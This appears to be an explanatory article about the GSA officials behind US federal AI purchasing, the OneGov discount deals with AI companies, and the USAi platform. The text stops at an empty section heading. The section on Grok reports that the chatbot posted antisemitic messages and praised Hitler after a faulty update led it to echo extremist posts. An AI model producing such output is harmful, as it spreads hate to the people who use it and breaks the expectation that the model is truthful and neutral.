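# The General Services Administration officials behind US federal AI purchasing and USAi

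## GSA and the officials who ran its AI work

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys common goods and services for other US government agencies and manages their buildings. Congress created it in 1949 on the advice of the Hoover Commission, a panel led by former president Herbert Hoover, which wanted one agency to do the purchasing that each department was doing for itself. Most of GSA's work involves leases, vehicles, travel, charge cards and software licences. Since 2025 it has also become a main route by which federal agencies get AI models. Its leaders negotiated discounts with AI companies under a strategy called OneGov and opened USAi, a shared platform where agencies test and use the models. They also came into conflict with suppliers, especially Anthropic, over the terms of sale.

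Between January 2025 and November 2026, GSA had three heads, three chiefs of its contracting arm and three directors of its technology arm, so who was responsible for a given AI decision depends on when it was made. Several of these officials held other government jobs at the same time.

### How an agency buys through GSA

An administrator nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate runs GSA, and an acting administrator fills the post between confirmed ones. The Public Buildings Service is responsible for buildings and the Federal Acquisition Service (FAS) for purchasing. FAS, led by a commissioner, negotiates and runs government-wide contracts. It handles more than $125 billion in business with about 16,000 companies and serves more than 80 agencies, according to a GSA release cited in *GSA appoints former banking exec as new government contracting head* (Will, 2026).

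Technology Transformation Services (TTS) is part of FAS, and its director has usually also been a deputy commissioner there. FAS makes deals with companies, while TTS builds and runs shared digital services. Its portfolio includes Login.gov, the government's single sign-on, as well as Cloud.gov and the security programme FedRAMP (Will, 2026, *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency*). AI blurs this division somewhat, because a cheap model is of little use to an agency that has no secure place to run it.

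GSA does much of this business through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), its standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. To join, a company sends GSA an offer with its products, prices and terms. A contracting officer negotiates with the company and, if the officer finds the prices fair and reasonable, awards a contract that can run for up to twenty years with extensions. The schedule is called "multiple award" because many companies hold contracts for the same kinds of product.

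An agency that needs something can then skip most of a normal procurement. Its buyer searches the listings or requests quotes on a GSA website, compares offers, asks for a better price where possible, and orders directly from the company. For larger purchases, the buyer must seek several offers. The agency pays from its own budget. FAS supports itself largely through fees. The schedule fee has long been 0.75% of sales, which companies include in their prices and pass on to GSA.

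Each order carries the terms of the underlying contract, so a clause that GSA writes into the schedule can reach thousands of orders at agencies that had no part in negotiating it. A manufacturer does not need its own schedule contract. Many software makers sell through resellers, which hold the contract, handle the paperwork and add a markup.

A contract sets price and terms, but security requires a separate check. For cloud services, which include nearly all commercial AI models, the government-wide check is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011 and which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In the traditional process, a provider documents how its service meets a federal list of security controls, and an independent assessor tests it. Other agencies can then reuse the resulting file instead of repeating the work. This process often took many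 months, partly because a provider first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. In 2025, GSA began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x to cut approval from months to weeks, according to FedScoop's *Stephen Ehikian leaves GSA to lead enterprise AI firm*.

Even then, one of the agency's own senior officials has to sign an authority to operate before the agency can use the service. This is a formal decision that the system is secure enough for that agency's data and purposes and that the agency accepts the remaining risk. Without that signature, the agency's employees cannot use an AI model even if it has a contract, a discount and a FedRAMP authorisation.

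### The White House instructions

President Trump expanded GSA's role on March 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14240. He directed agency heads to propose how GSA would take over their domestic purchasing of common goods and services, a category that includes information technology. According to the order, the government was spending about $490 billion a year on this category. He also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to put GSA in charge of government-wide contracts for information technology.

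Officials presented the order as a return to the agency's original mission. *GSA's centralization push is a return to its roots* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that GSA's acting acquisition chief argued that consolidation follows the mission the Hoover Commission had set out 77 years earlier. The historical claim is fair, but it doesn't show whether one large buyer gets better terms for AI than many small ones, which depends on the deals themselves.

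Two OMB memoranda of April 2025 set the rules specifically for AI. M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, required each agency to have a chief AI officer and a governance board, publish an inventory of its AI uses, and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal.

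In M-25-22, its memo on buying AI, OMB told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor, keep control of their data, and bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. OMB also told GSA to produce guides for federal buyers of AI and an online repository where agencies could share contract language and other tools.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, the White House recommended that every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model have access to one, as far as practicable. It also proposed a GSA "AI procurement toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models while complying with privacy and data rules. USAi, which opened in August 2025, closely fits that description.

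### The heads of GSA

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Stephen Ehikian (acting) | January 20 to July 21, 2025 |
| | Michael Rigas (acting) | July 21 to December 2025 |
| | Edward Forst | from December 24, 2025 |
| Deputy administrator | Stephen Ehikian | January to September 2025 |
| | Michael Lynch | from January 20, 2026; departure reported September 30, 2026 |
| FAS commissioner | Josh Gruenbaum | January 2025 to April 2026 |
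| | Laura Stanton (acting) | April to November 2026 |
| | Jennifer Hill | appointment announced November 4, 2026 |
| TTS director | Thomas Shedd | January 2025 to February 2026 |
| | Gregory Barbaccia (acting) | February to August 2026 |
| | Sam Corcos (acting) | from August 2026 |
| GSA chief AI officer | Zach Whitman | in post by June 2024 |

Robin Carnahan, the last administrator under President Biden, left in January 2025 (GlobeSt, *White House picks former CW CEO to lead GSA*, 2025). Her acting successor, Stephen Ehikian, took the oath on Trump's first day back in office. He had sold two software companies to Salesforce and had most recently been its vice president of AI products, according to GSA's *Stephen Ehikian appointed Acting Administrator and Deputy Administrator* (2025). The tasks listed in the announcement included speeding up technology adoption and working closely with the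 Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort initially led by Elon Musk. In an email to staff, Ehikian complained that GSA's priorities had moved "from efficiency to ideology", Federal News Network's *GSA's new leadership mostly comes from tech, finance sectors* reported.

Ehikian led GSA for six months before Rigas took over as acting administrator on July 21, 2025. Ehikian stayed on as deputy. Some employees speculated that the change resulted from quarrels over DOGE, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department deputy Michael Rigas tapped as acting GSA head* (2025), but GSA gave no such reason. Rigas had served at GSA twice before and had been acting federal chief information officer in Trump's first term. He also remained a deputy secretary of state, as FedScoop's *State Department deputy Michael Rigas named GSA’s acting chief* confirmed, so GSA had a part-time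 head during the months when it signed its first AI discounts and opened USAi.

Ehikian left in September to become chief executive of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses. In his farewell email, which FedScoop obtained, he listed the OneGov deals among the achievements of his tenure and predicted they would save billions.

The Senate confirmed Edward Forst as GSA administrator on December 18, 2025, in a 53–43 vote on a batch of nominees, according to FedScoop's *Senate confirms Edward Forst as next GSA administrator*. He took the oath six days later. Forst had run the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, sat on the management committee of Goldman Sachs and advised a Treasury secretary, according to GSA (2025). His four priorities were a smaller property portfolio, a unified acquisition system, more small-business suppliers, and new technology across the agencies. At his Senate hearing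 he promised that GSA would play "an important leadership role" in the AI Action Plan, as GovCIO Media's *New GSA Chief Pledges AI-Driven Modernization* reported. He was still administrator in November 2026.

Forst gave responsibility for AI within the agency to his deputy, Michael Lynch. Lynch had held senior posts at Eli Lilly and SpaceX and had run a British company that uses AI to detect cancer early. He joined GSA as a senior adviser in January 2025 and carried out the deputy's duties from March to July of that year, when Ehikian was both head of the agency and deputy administrator and delegated the deputy's job to him, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Michael Lynch becomes GSA deputy administrator again* (2026). When Forst formally appointed Lynch deputy in January 2026, he also made him chief operating officer and asked him to oversee automation and "champion the agencywide artificial intelligence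 strategy" (GSA, 2026). That work concerned GSA's own use of AI more than what it bought for others. About eight months later, *GSA's deputy administrator to depart government* (Konkel, 2026) reported that Lynch was leaving.

### Josh Gruenbaum and the contracting arm

Josh Gruenbaum, the FAS commissioner, did more than any other official to shape what GSA bought and how. He studied law and business at New York University and worked on restructurings and mergers at the investment bank Moelis & Company and the investment firm KKR, where he spent nearly five years and was a director on the credit team. He seems to have had no earlier job in the public sector. When he was appointed in January 2025, he said he looked forward to "aligning closely with DOGE" so that taxpayers would get necessary services at the best price, according to GSA. Six months later, POLITICO reported that Steve Davis,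 DOGE's operational head, had installed Gruenbaum and two others as its new leaders, according to Nextgov/FCW.

Under Gruenbaum, FAS first required the large consulting firms to justify their federal contracts and propose savings, then turned to technology resellers. He sent four rounds of letters to contractors, according to Federal News Network's *Gruenbaum leaving as GSA FAS commissioner*. He demanded pricing data and pressed companies towards outcome-based contracts, under which the government pays for results rather than hours worked.

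Gruenbaum wanted to cap resellers' markups at 5%, but resellers and others inside and outside government strongly resisted the idea. The argument for a cap is that agencies get little for a large markup when a reseller only passes on a licence. Resellers generally answer that they also carry the cost of compliance, extend credit while agencies pay slowly, and bring in small manufacturers that could not handle a federal contract alone, so a flat cap could drive out useful resellers along with those that add little. GSA's *News releases* show that by early 2026 the agency was asking industry for ideas on oversight of the reseller market, which suggests that the matter was still far from settled.

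Industry people told Federal News Network that the requests for data had led to little direct change. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a sympathetic account of Gruenbaum's tenure gives their view some support, because the main result it can point to is indirect. He and his staff used some of the data to build OneGov. If GSA knows what resellers add to a manufacturer's price, it has a reason to go directly to the manufacturer and some idea of what to ask for.

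At an event in August 2025, Gruenbaum said he wanted to get "GSA back to its core roots" as the government's back office for procurement, and he credited this return with making OneGov possible, according to MeriTalk. The term "back office" fits the consolidation order better than it fits his own conduct in the job, which went further. A back office processes the orders that others send it, while Gruenbaum questioned whether other agencies needed their consultants at all and tried to set the profit margins of a whole trade.

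He left in April 2026, after fifteen months. GSA also removed Anthropic during his term. For more than six months before he left, he had worked largely on foreign affairs, in Israel and Europe. In January 2026 the White House named him a senior adviser to the Board of Peace, the body Trump set up to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza. GSA did not say where he was going next, but several people told Federal News Network they expected him to do related foreign-affairs work out of the White House. Forst did not mention him in the email to staff about the change.

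His deputy, Laura Stanton, presumably handled part of the daily running of FAS in those months, and then became acting commissioner. Unlike the other officials, she is a civil servant, who started at GSA as a management intern in 1997. She had led the information technology category before becoming deputy commissioner in April 2025, as FedScoop's *Laura Stanton* noted, so she was the only person at the top of FAS who had spent years buying software for the government. Former GSA executives praised the choice. She worked on both the OneGov AI deals and the policy for buying AI, so there was more continuity between the two commissioners than their different backgrounds would suggest.

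Forst again chose someone from finance, Jennifer Hill, as the permanent commissioner. GSA announced her appointment on November 4, 2026. Hill had been chief financial officer of Bank of America Merrill Lynch and a managing director at Goldman Sachs, where Forst had also worked. She had advised GSA on consolidating procurement since February. She said her goals were to "buy smarter, move faster, and reduce fraud", Will reported.

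### The technology arm and the chief AI officer

Ann Lewis, who had led TTS since 2022, left in November 2024, according to GSA's *U.S. General Services Administration announces departure of TTS Director* (2024), so TTS had an acting director when Trump took office. Thomas Shedd, a mechanical engineer, took over in January 2025. He had spent eight years at Tesla, where he built software to run vehicle and battery factories. On arrival he said that TTS should speed up the adoption of technology across agencies for "rapid gains in efficiency". Within weeks GSA closed 18F, its in-house software consultancy and TTS's best-known team. In February 2026 Shedd became senior adviser for fraud prevention, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*.

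His replacement, Gregory Barbaccia, already had two jobs. He was the federal chief information officer at OMB and, since the release of the AI Action Plan, the first federal chief AI officer, according to Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026). After adding TTS, he both oversaw AI policy for the whole government and ran the GSA unit that supplies many of its shared services. This arrangement can speed up decisions, but it also means he oversees some of his own work.

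Barbaccia left government at the end of August 2026, and his successor at TTS, Sam Corcos, also had other duties. Corcos, co-founder of a health technology company, had come to Washington with DOGE and was chief information officer of the Treasury. He kept that job and became acting director of TTS, acting deputy commissioner of FAS and acting head of Login.gov (Will, 2026, *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*). In the same round of changes, GSA moved to reinstate the director of FedRAMP (Robles, 2026, *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*).

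A month later, Corcos wrote to several TTS employees and gave them until that Friday to submit a résumé for "potential reassignment" elsewhere in GSA. They could also resign or retire early. A GSA spokesperson told Will the aim was to focus talent on the agency's highest priorities. TTS had no permanent director from February 2026 until at least that September, and it was preparing to lose staff to other offices as agencies came to depend more on shared technology.

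Zach Whitman was GSA's chief AI officer by June 2024, under Biden, and kept the post under the new administration. When GSA (2024) quoted him that June on unease about AI, he recalled that GSA had been among the first agencies to bring the internet and email into federal offices. Whitman was responsible for AI at GSA, whereas Barbaccia, whose similar title is easy to confuse with his, was responsible for AI across the government. According to Reynolds, in *Dr. Zach Whitman*, Whitman was also GSA's chief data scientist and played a key part in developing GSAi, an AI tool for the agency's own staff that later grew into USAi. He worked more on building tools than on negotiating with vendors, and his influence is easier to see in USAi than in the contracts.

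### The AI Center of Excellence

GSA had tried to help other agencies with AI before these appointees arrived. In 2017 it set up the Centers of Excellence, teams within TTS that act as in-house consultants to other agencies on subjects such as cloud computing and data analysis. The Department of Agriculture was the first client. GSA added a center for AI in 2019, and one of its first partners was the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Krista Kinnard directed the center early on, and Anil Chaudhry later led its work on putting AI into practice at agencies. The center's most lasting product was probably the *AI Guide for Government*, a handbook for officials on organising data, staff and projects before they start on AI.

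Congress then gave the center a legal basis through the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed that December as part of a large spending bill. The Act required GSA to run an AI Center of Excellence to help agencies adopt AI. The center was to bring together people from government, industry and universities, publish information on federal AI projects, and advise agencies and OMB on buying and using AI. The Act gave it no authority to buy for other agencies or to make them follow its advice.

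Congress also set the mandate to expire five years after enactment. Unless lawmakers renewed it, it lapsed on December 27, 2025, three days after Forst took office. The broader Centers of Excellence continued past that date, at least in name, since Will still listed them as part of TTS in September 2026.

No single office took over the AI center's work. A council of agencies' chief AI officers under OMB now does much of the convening, and GSA as a whole became responsible for the guides to buying AI under M-25-22. Agencies can try out AI models on USAi. The center's staff used to advise agencies, which then found their own suppliers and software. Under OneGov and USAi, GSA negotiates the price and runs the platform itself.

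## The OneGov agreements for discounted AI models

GSA announced the OneGov strategy in April 2025. Until then, agencies had negotiated separately for the same software, mostly with resellers, and often paid different prices. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates with the manufacturer as if the government were one customer. The strategy covers AI, other software and cloud services. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 the agency had signed 19 agreements with AI developers and other companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle.

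### How an agreement works

Most OneGov agreements are temporary discounts on products that agencies can order through the schedule. The manufacturer sends GSA a list of products, proposed prices and details of its existing federal contracts and security status. GSA checks whether agencies already use the product widely, whether the discount is at least as good as the best one available, how much it would save and how long it would last. If GSA and the manufacturer agree on a price and common terms, every eligible agency can use them to order. The normal schedule rules still apply, and an agency can try to negotiate a lower price, according to *OneGov IT*, a GSA web page for buyers.

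GSA wants to contract directly with manufacturers, but getting a schedule contract takes time, so most of the early AI deals went through resellers. The reseller is usually Carahsoft, one of the largest sellers of information technology to the government. The AI company agrees on a price with GSA, Carahsoft lists it on its own schedule contract, and the agency sends the order to Carahsoft.

Some officials worried that this puts too many parties between an agency and its supplier. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, argued in FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that a general statement of work for the whole government cannot hold a contractor to what one agency needs. Lawrence Hale, the acting head of GSA's information technology category, replied that GSA negotiates price and terms at the start, then leaves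 support to the manufacturer and its partners. OpenAI's head of government sales gave a similar account. Horton's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because an agency that wants stricter terms has to negotiate them itself, and OneGov was meant to spare agencies that work.

### The first offers

On August 5, 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule, which gave agencies a contract to order from. Josh Gruenbaum, then the FAS commissioner, said in GSA's announcement that the agency was looking for truthful, accurate and transparent models with "freedom from ideological bias". The next day, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would sell ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Anthropic matched the price that month and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google, xAI and Perplexity then each offered lower prices.

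| Company | Product | Price | Coverage | End of offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Federal agencies | September 30, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Federal civilian agencies, Congress and the courts | August 10, 2026, later extended to October 31 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Federal agencies | First announced as the end of 2026; now February 2027 |
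| xAI | Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | Federal agencies | March 14, 2027 |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | Federal agencies | March 31, 2027 |
| Meta | Open models | No flat fee | Federal agencies | None announced |

Meta's agreement differs from the others because its Llama models were already free to download, though Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* described the agreement as discounted access to open source models. An agency that uses Llama pays mainly for the computers and staff to run it. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year as part of a larger deal on its office and cloud software.

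Anthropic's price was $1 per agency. GSA's lists of May and August 2026 both have "$1 per User", which some press reports repeated, but this label was almost certainly a mistake. In its original release, GSA promised "Access for $1 Per Agency", and the purchase guide in Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative* has "Price per organization". Carahsoft was the only company that sold the offer, so it had to know what it was charging for. A change of terms when the offer was extended cannot explain the "per User" label, because it was already on GSA's list in May, when the original end date still applied.

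The difference matters a good deal. For a department of 50,000 people, $1 per user would have been $50,000.

The $1 offers limited access to the companies' models. Carahsoft restricted the Claude offer to Haiku and Sonnet, excluding Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, although GSA had promised access to "frontier models" in its release. OpenAI's offer included unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. Government Executive's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* reported that OpenAI promised not to train its models on federal employees' prompts or the replies.

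### From a flat fee to tokens

By the summer of 2026, the offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all due to end on September 30. Under the replacement deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, customers pay a rate per million tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a model takes in and produces.

OpenAI signed first, and on September 10, 2026, GSA announced a 50% discount on its tokens for 27 months from October 1. Agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum order or spending commitment. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms from OpenAI, resellers or some cloud marketplaces. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Laura Stanton, then acting FAS commissioner, said that agencies had wanted to try AI before a long procurement,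 and that paying by use was "the next logical step" as they made AI part of their regular work.

Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) points out that GSA's web summary of the agreement includes terms missing from its news release. The government gets most-favoured pricing, which generally means that a seller may not give comparable customers a better price. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two sides will review progress after one year. The usage data requirement could be the most valuable of these terms, because GSA needs to know what agencies use to negotiate the next contract well.

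Anthropic extended its first offer by one month, to October 31, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). GSA had interrupted that offer earlier in 2026 when it removed the company. The new agreement, announced on October 27, takes 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API, which programmers use to build the model into their own software. It has no minimum spend and covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Agencies can buy directly from Anthropic at this price, and the company expected to offer it through cloud providers within months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). The announcement mentions neither most-favoured pricing nor usage data for GSA.

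Google has kept its flat fee. Its offer was first due to end on September 30, then on November 15. The price list in GSA's *Buy SI*, updated on November 25, 2026, now lists Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term GSA's website now uses for AI.) The same list shows Anthropic's discount ending in January 2029 and OpenAI's in December 2028.

An example with invented usage and prices shows how much the change can matter. Suppose 2,000 employees each send a chatbot 20 requests a day for 220 working days, and an average request uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. In a year, they would use 26.4 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens. At list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the agency would owe $96,800 before any discount. Suppose 100 of these employees also use coding agents, which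 work through long tasks on their own, and each person's agents use 10 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens every working day. That would add $484,000 at list prices.

| Pricing | Yearly bill, chatbot only | Yearly bill with 100 coding-agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $1 per agency | $1 | $1 |
| Tokens at list price | $96,800 | $580,800 |
| Tokens at 40% off | $58,080 | $348,480 |
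| Tokens at 50% off | $48,400 | $290,400 |

One employee in twenty makes the bill six times as large, and the discount does not change that ratio. Waiving a $15 monthly licence fee would save this agency $360,000 a year, far more than it would save from a 50% discount on tokens for ordinary chatbot use.

Analysts have raised this problem with token pricing in general. The research firm Gartner argued that customers struggle to predict their costs because vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of spending. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, presented both views alongside GSA's position that the price "scales with actual use". GSA also advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports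 regularly. A limit protects the budget, but an agency that reaches it in August has to find more money or stop work until the new fiscal year starts in October, a choice it did not face under a flat fee.

### What the savings figures measure

In April 2026, GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* credited the strategy's 20 agreements with $1.1 billion in savings. A GSA spokesperson expected the total to reach $1.5 billion by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s OneGov Initiative Saved $1.1B in First Year*. Michael Lynch, then GSA's deputy administrator, put it at $1.2 billion in July (Edwards, 2026, *Mike Lynch*). Four weeks later it was over $1.6 billion (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). GSA's figure in September was $1.68 billion. More than four-fifths of those claimed savings, about $1.4 billion, came from AI agreements, under which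 agencies bought products for around a dollar.

GSA does not explain in its announcements how it calculates these sums or what prices it compares against. The sums may include cost avoidance, since GSA asks companies for projected "cost savings/avoidance". Cost avoidance is money that a buyer would have spent at some other price, whether or not it had planned to make the purchase. Dividing $1.4 billion by the 3.5 million employees who GSA says have access gives $400 each, close to the list price of a year's business subscription to a chatbot, so GSA may well have multiplied something like a list price by the number of people covered.

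If so, the figure greatly overstates the money saved. Emily Murphy, a former GSA administrator, told FedScoop that a deal is good only if the buyer needs the product and the price is below what the buyer would have accepted. Few agencies would have paid $400 a head to give every employee a chatbot in 2025. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the deals as a way for agencies that had had only "early, light contact" with the technology to experiment on low-risk tasks. Without OneGov, many of them would presumably have bought few licences or none.

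The claim is stronger for software that agencies were already buying, because the new bill can be compared with the old one. But that software accounts for less than $300 million of the total.

No independent audit of the savings seems to be public. The new OpenAI agreement will give GSA more data, but OpenAI supplies that data and has an interest in showing large savings. Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion, but this forecast depends on how much agencies buy.

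### Access and use

In May 2026, Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under OneGov and that these had brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people. GSA raised the number to roughly 3.5 million in September. MeriTalk had called nearly the same number of people "users", but some may never have opened the program, since everyone an order covers gains access the day the department pays its dollar. The number is well above the roughly two million federal civilian employees outside the Postal Service, so it probably includes military personnel or counts some people more than once.

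An agency may wait some time to use a product it has ordered, because it must authorise the product first. ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government did not receive FedRAMP authorisation at the Low level, which is for the least sensitive data, until early 2026, months after their discounts began.

The companies have published some usage figures. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop in August that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government, but a month later OpenAI said over 1 million government employees had access. Anthropic reported in October that about 500 government organisations used Claude and that usage at federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year. It did not give the starting number, so most employees with access could still not be using Claude.

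### Dependence on introductory prices

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, criticized the $1 offers. She argued that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk, but the real costs come later, when employees have built their work around one product. She said most people put up with a tool rather than move their projects to another. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) also quoted her warning that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". Horton said the price could go from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute". Federal purchasing rules have long warned contracting officers about "buying-in", where a company bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss once the customer depends on it.

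GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying agencies remain free to choose among products. Hale said the agency had deliberately kept the offers short to make it easy to start. Smeltzer acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase" but said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, as FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reported. This suggests that at least some agencies gained bargaining power. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had expected companies to justify their renewal prices with figures on usage and running costs.

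The 2026 renewals were better for agencies than Tillipman's warning implied. OpenAI and Anthropic offered large discounts for more than two years and required no spending commitment, so an agency can leave at any time without a penalty. She was right that the increase would be large in relative terms, as any increase from a dollar would be. However, the discounts are percentages, so agencies will pay more if list prices rise, and neither company's announcement mentions a cap on list prices. OpenAI's most-favoured pricing offers some protection, because raising prices for everyone would be costly for the company.

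Google extended its offer, so until February 2027 an agency with a growing bill for ChatGPT or Claude can get Gemini for 47 cents. If few agencies move even part of their work to Gemini, either the products differ more than their buyers supposed or the habits Tillipman described are strong.

### Resellers and small companies

OneGov threatens resellers by design, and the order in which GSA approaches manufacturers favours large companies. The first tier is for companies with more than $500 million a year in federal sales and customers at all 24 of the largest agencies, while companies below $10 million fall outside all four tiers. GSA evidently made room for AI companies that were new to government, but these were already well funded and could afford to give a product away for a year, whereas a small AI company that needs revenue can't match a price of 25 cents.

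GSA answers that resellers remain essential for installation, security and support, and that manufacturers will have to show real subcontracting with small businesses. Hale said in June 2025 that he wanted to "flip" the relationship between manufacturers and resellers, but by December he said that manufacturers lacked the capabilities to do resellers' jobs. One reseller executive told FedScoop that the company had seen no significant change.

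So far the AI deals have done more to concentrate the reseller trade than to end it. Carahsoft was the only reseller for the $1 Claude offer, and GSA's November 2026 list still directs buyers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to a reseller. Perplexity is the exception, having signed directly with GSA in November 2025. GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business came only in October 2026, a year and a half after the strategy began, according to Konkel (2026) in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. The business, (US)AI, is a Maryland software firm unrelated to GSA's USAi platform.

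### Grok

In July 2025, about two months before xAI's offer began, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update, which it said had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. Critics of the deal doubted that a model with this record could meet the standard of truthfulness and neutrality that Gruenbaum had set out in August.

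GSA's answer on competition also applies here. It lists several models and lets agencies choose among them, and agencies must authorise any product before they use it. An agency that distrusts Grok does not have to use it. But the security review for authorisation mainly covers data protection, so an agency could complete it without learning much about what the model is likely to say. When GSA announced its standard in August 2025, it did not describe a test that a model had to pass before joining the schedule.

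## USAi, the shared platform for testing and using models

GSA built USAi so agencies could run AI models securely and find out which ones suit their work. Employees use models from several companies on one website, and managers can see usage and costs. USAi began as a free trial in August 2025, and GSA set a price for it in September 2026.

### From GSAi to USAi

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own staff in March 2025. Employees had asked for generative AI, but GSA worried that commercial chatbots might not meet government security and privacy requirements, so it built its own chat tool and connected it to commercial models. When GSA announced the tool, Stephen Ehikian, then acting administrator, compared the rollout to "giving a personal computer to every worker." GSA was already planning to share the tool with other agencies. In August, Ehikian said more than half of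 GSA's staff used internal AI tools every day, according to Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*.

GSA opened USAi on August 14, 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said that copying the infrastructure for other agencies "really isn't that big of a lift".

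Whitman is the official most closely associated with the platform. He explained its design in public, described how GSA would approve models, and later worked with agencies on what to charge. Staff from TTS and GSA's IT department, which chief information officer David Shive leads, built USAi. One fellow planned the chat tool's features and another stabilised its code, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. Thomas Shedd headed TTS at the time, so he was responsible for part of the team, but there is little public evidence of what he contributed himself.

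### What an agency gets

An agency joins by talking to GSA's team, seeing a demonstration and signing a memorandum of understanding. GSA then sets up a separate environment for that agency's users. It planned a six-month trial, but the free period lasted about a year.

Most employees see only the chat tool, where they can question a model, upload documents and search the web. GSA gives the models standing instructions to stay neutral on politics, avoid polarising topics and offer only general guidance on law, health and procurement. The limit on guidance makes the tool less useful to a contracting officer with a hard question, but it may stop some employees from treating a chatbot's answer as official advice.

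Agencies can also connect their own software to the models, for example to search a large set of documents. GSA's *API Documentation* lists 27 models: ten each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. They include Claude Opus models, which the $1 Claude offer excluded. The choice of models varies by agency. All the models use the same interface, so a programmer can switch between them by changing little more than the model's name. This reduces the dependence on one company that Jessica Tillipman warned about, but the agency now depends on GSA's interface and may have to rewrite its instructions when it switches models.

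The connection allows three chat requests per second for each access key, which is enough for testing and small internal tools but probably too few for a busy public website. The chat tool's safeguards do not carry over to the connection. GSA applies a Microsoft content filter to the OpenAI and xAI models but adds nothing to the companies' own safeguards for the Google, Anthropic and Meta models. GSA says an agency that builds its own application is "fully responsible for security and safety".

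According to GSA's *Console*, managers get a console where they can follow use and costs, manage accounts, track how employees handle sensitive data and see GSA's tests of the models. Whitman told FedTech (2025) that these records help an agency find the "crossover point" at which a flat licence per person becomes cheaper than paying by the token. At the invented agency in the earlier pricing example, an ordinary chatbot user costs $48.40 a year in tokens at list prices, and a coding-agent user costs $4,840 more. An unlimited licence at $400 a year would save money only for the coding-agent user.

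### Government data

GSA describes USAi as a "FISMA Moderate" tool on its web page *Artificial intelligence*. FISMA is the federal information security law, and "moderate" is the middle of three levels, for systems where a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm.

The platform records each user's prompts, the replies, uploaded documents, web searches and clicks. According to GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the companies that make the models cannot see the prompts, replies or documents because the models run on cloud services that GSA controls access to. Administrators at the user's agency can access the logs for a limited time before the system deletes them, so the agency must copy anything it has to keep as federal records before then.

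GSA officials have described the agency's access to other agencies' data slightly differently. Shive said GSA walls off each agency's usage data and cannot see it. Whitman later said an agency's content is private, but GSA works with information on which agencies adopt which tools, for what purpose and with how many users. Both accounts can be true if GSA receives only totals and summaries.

### How GSA chooses models

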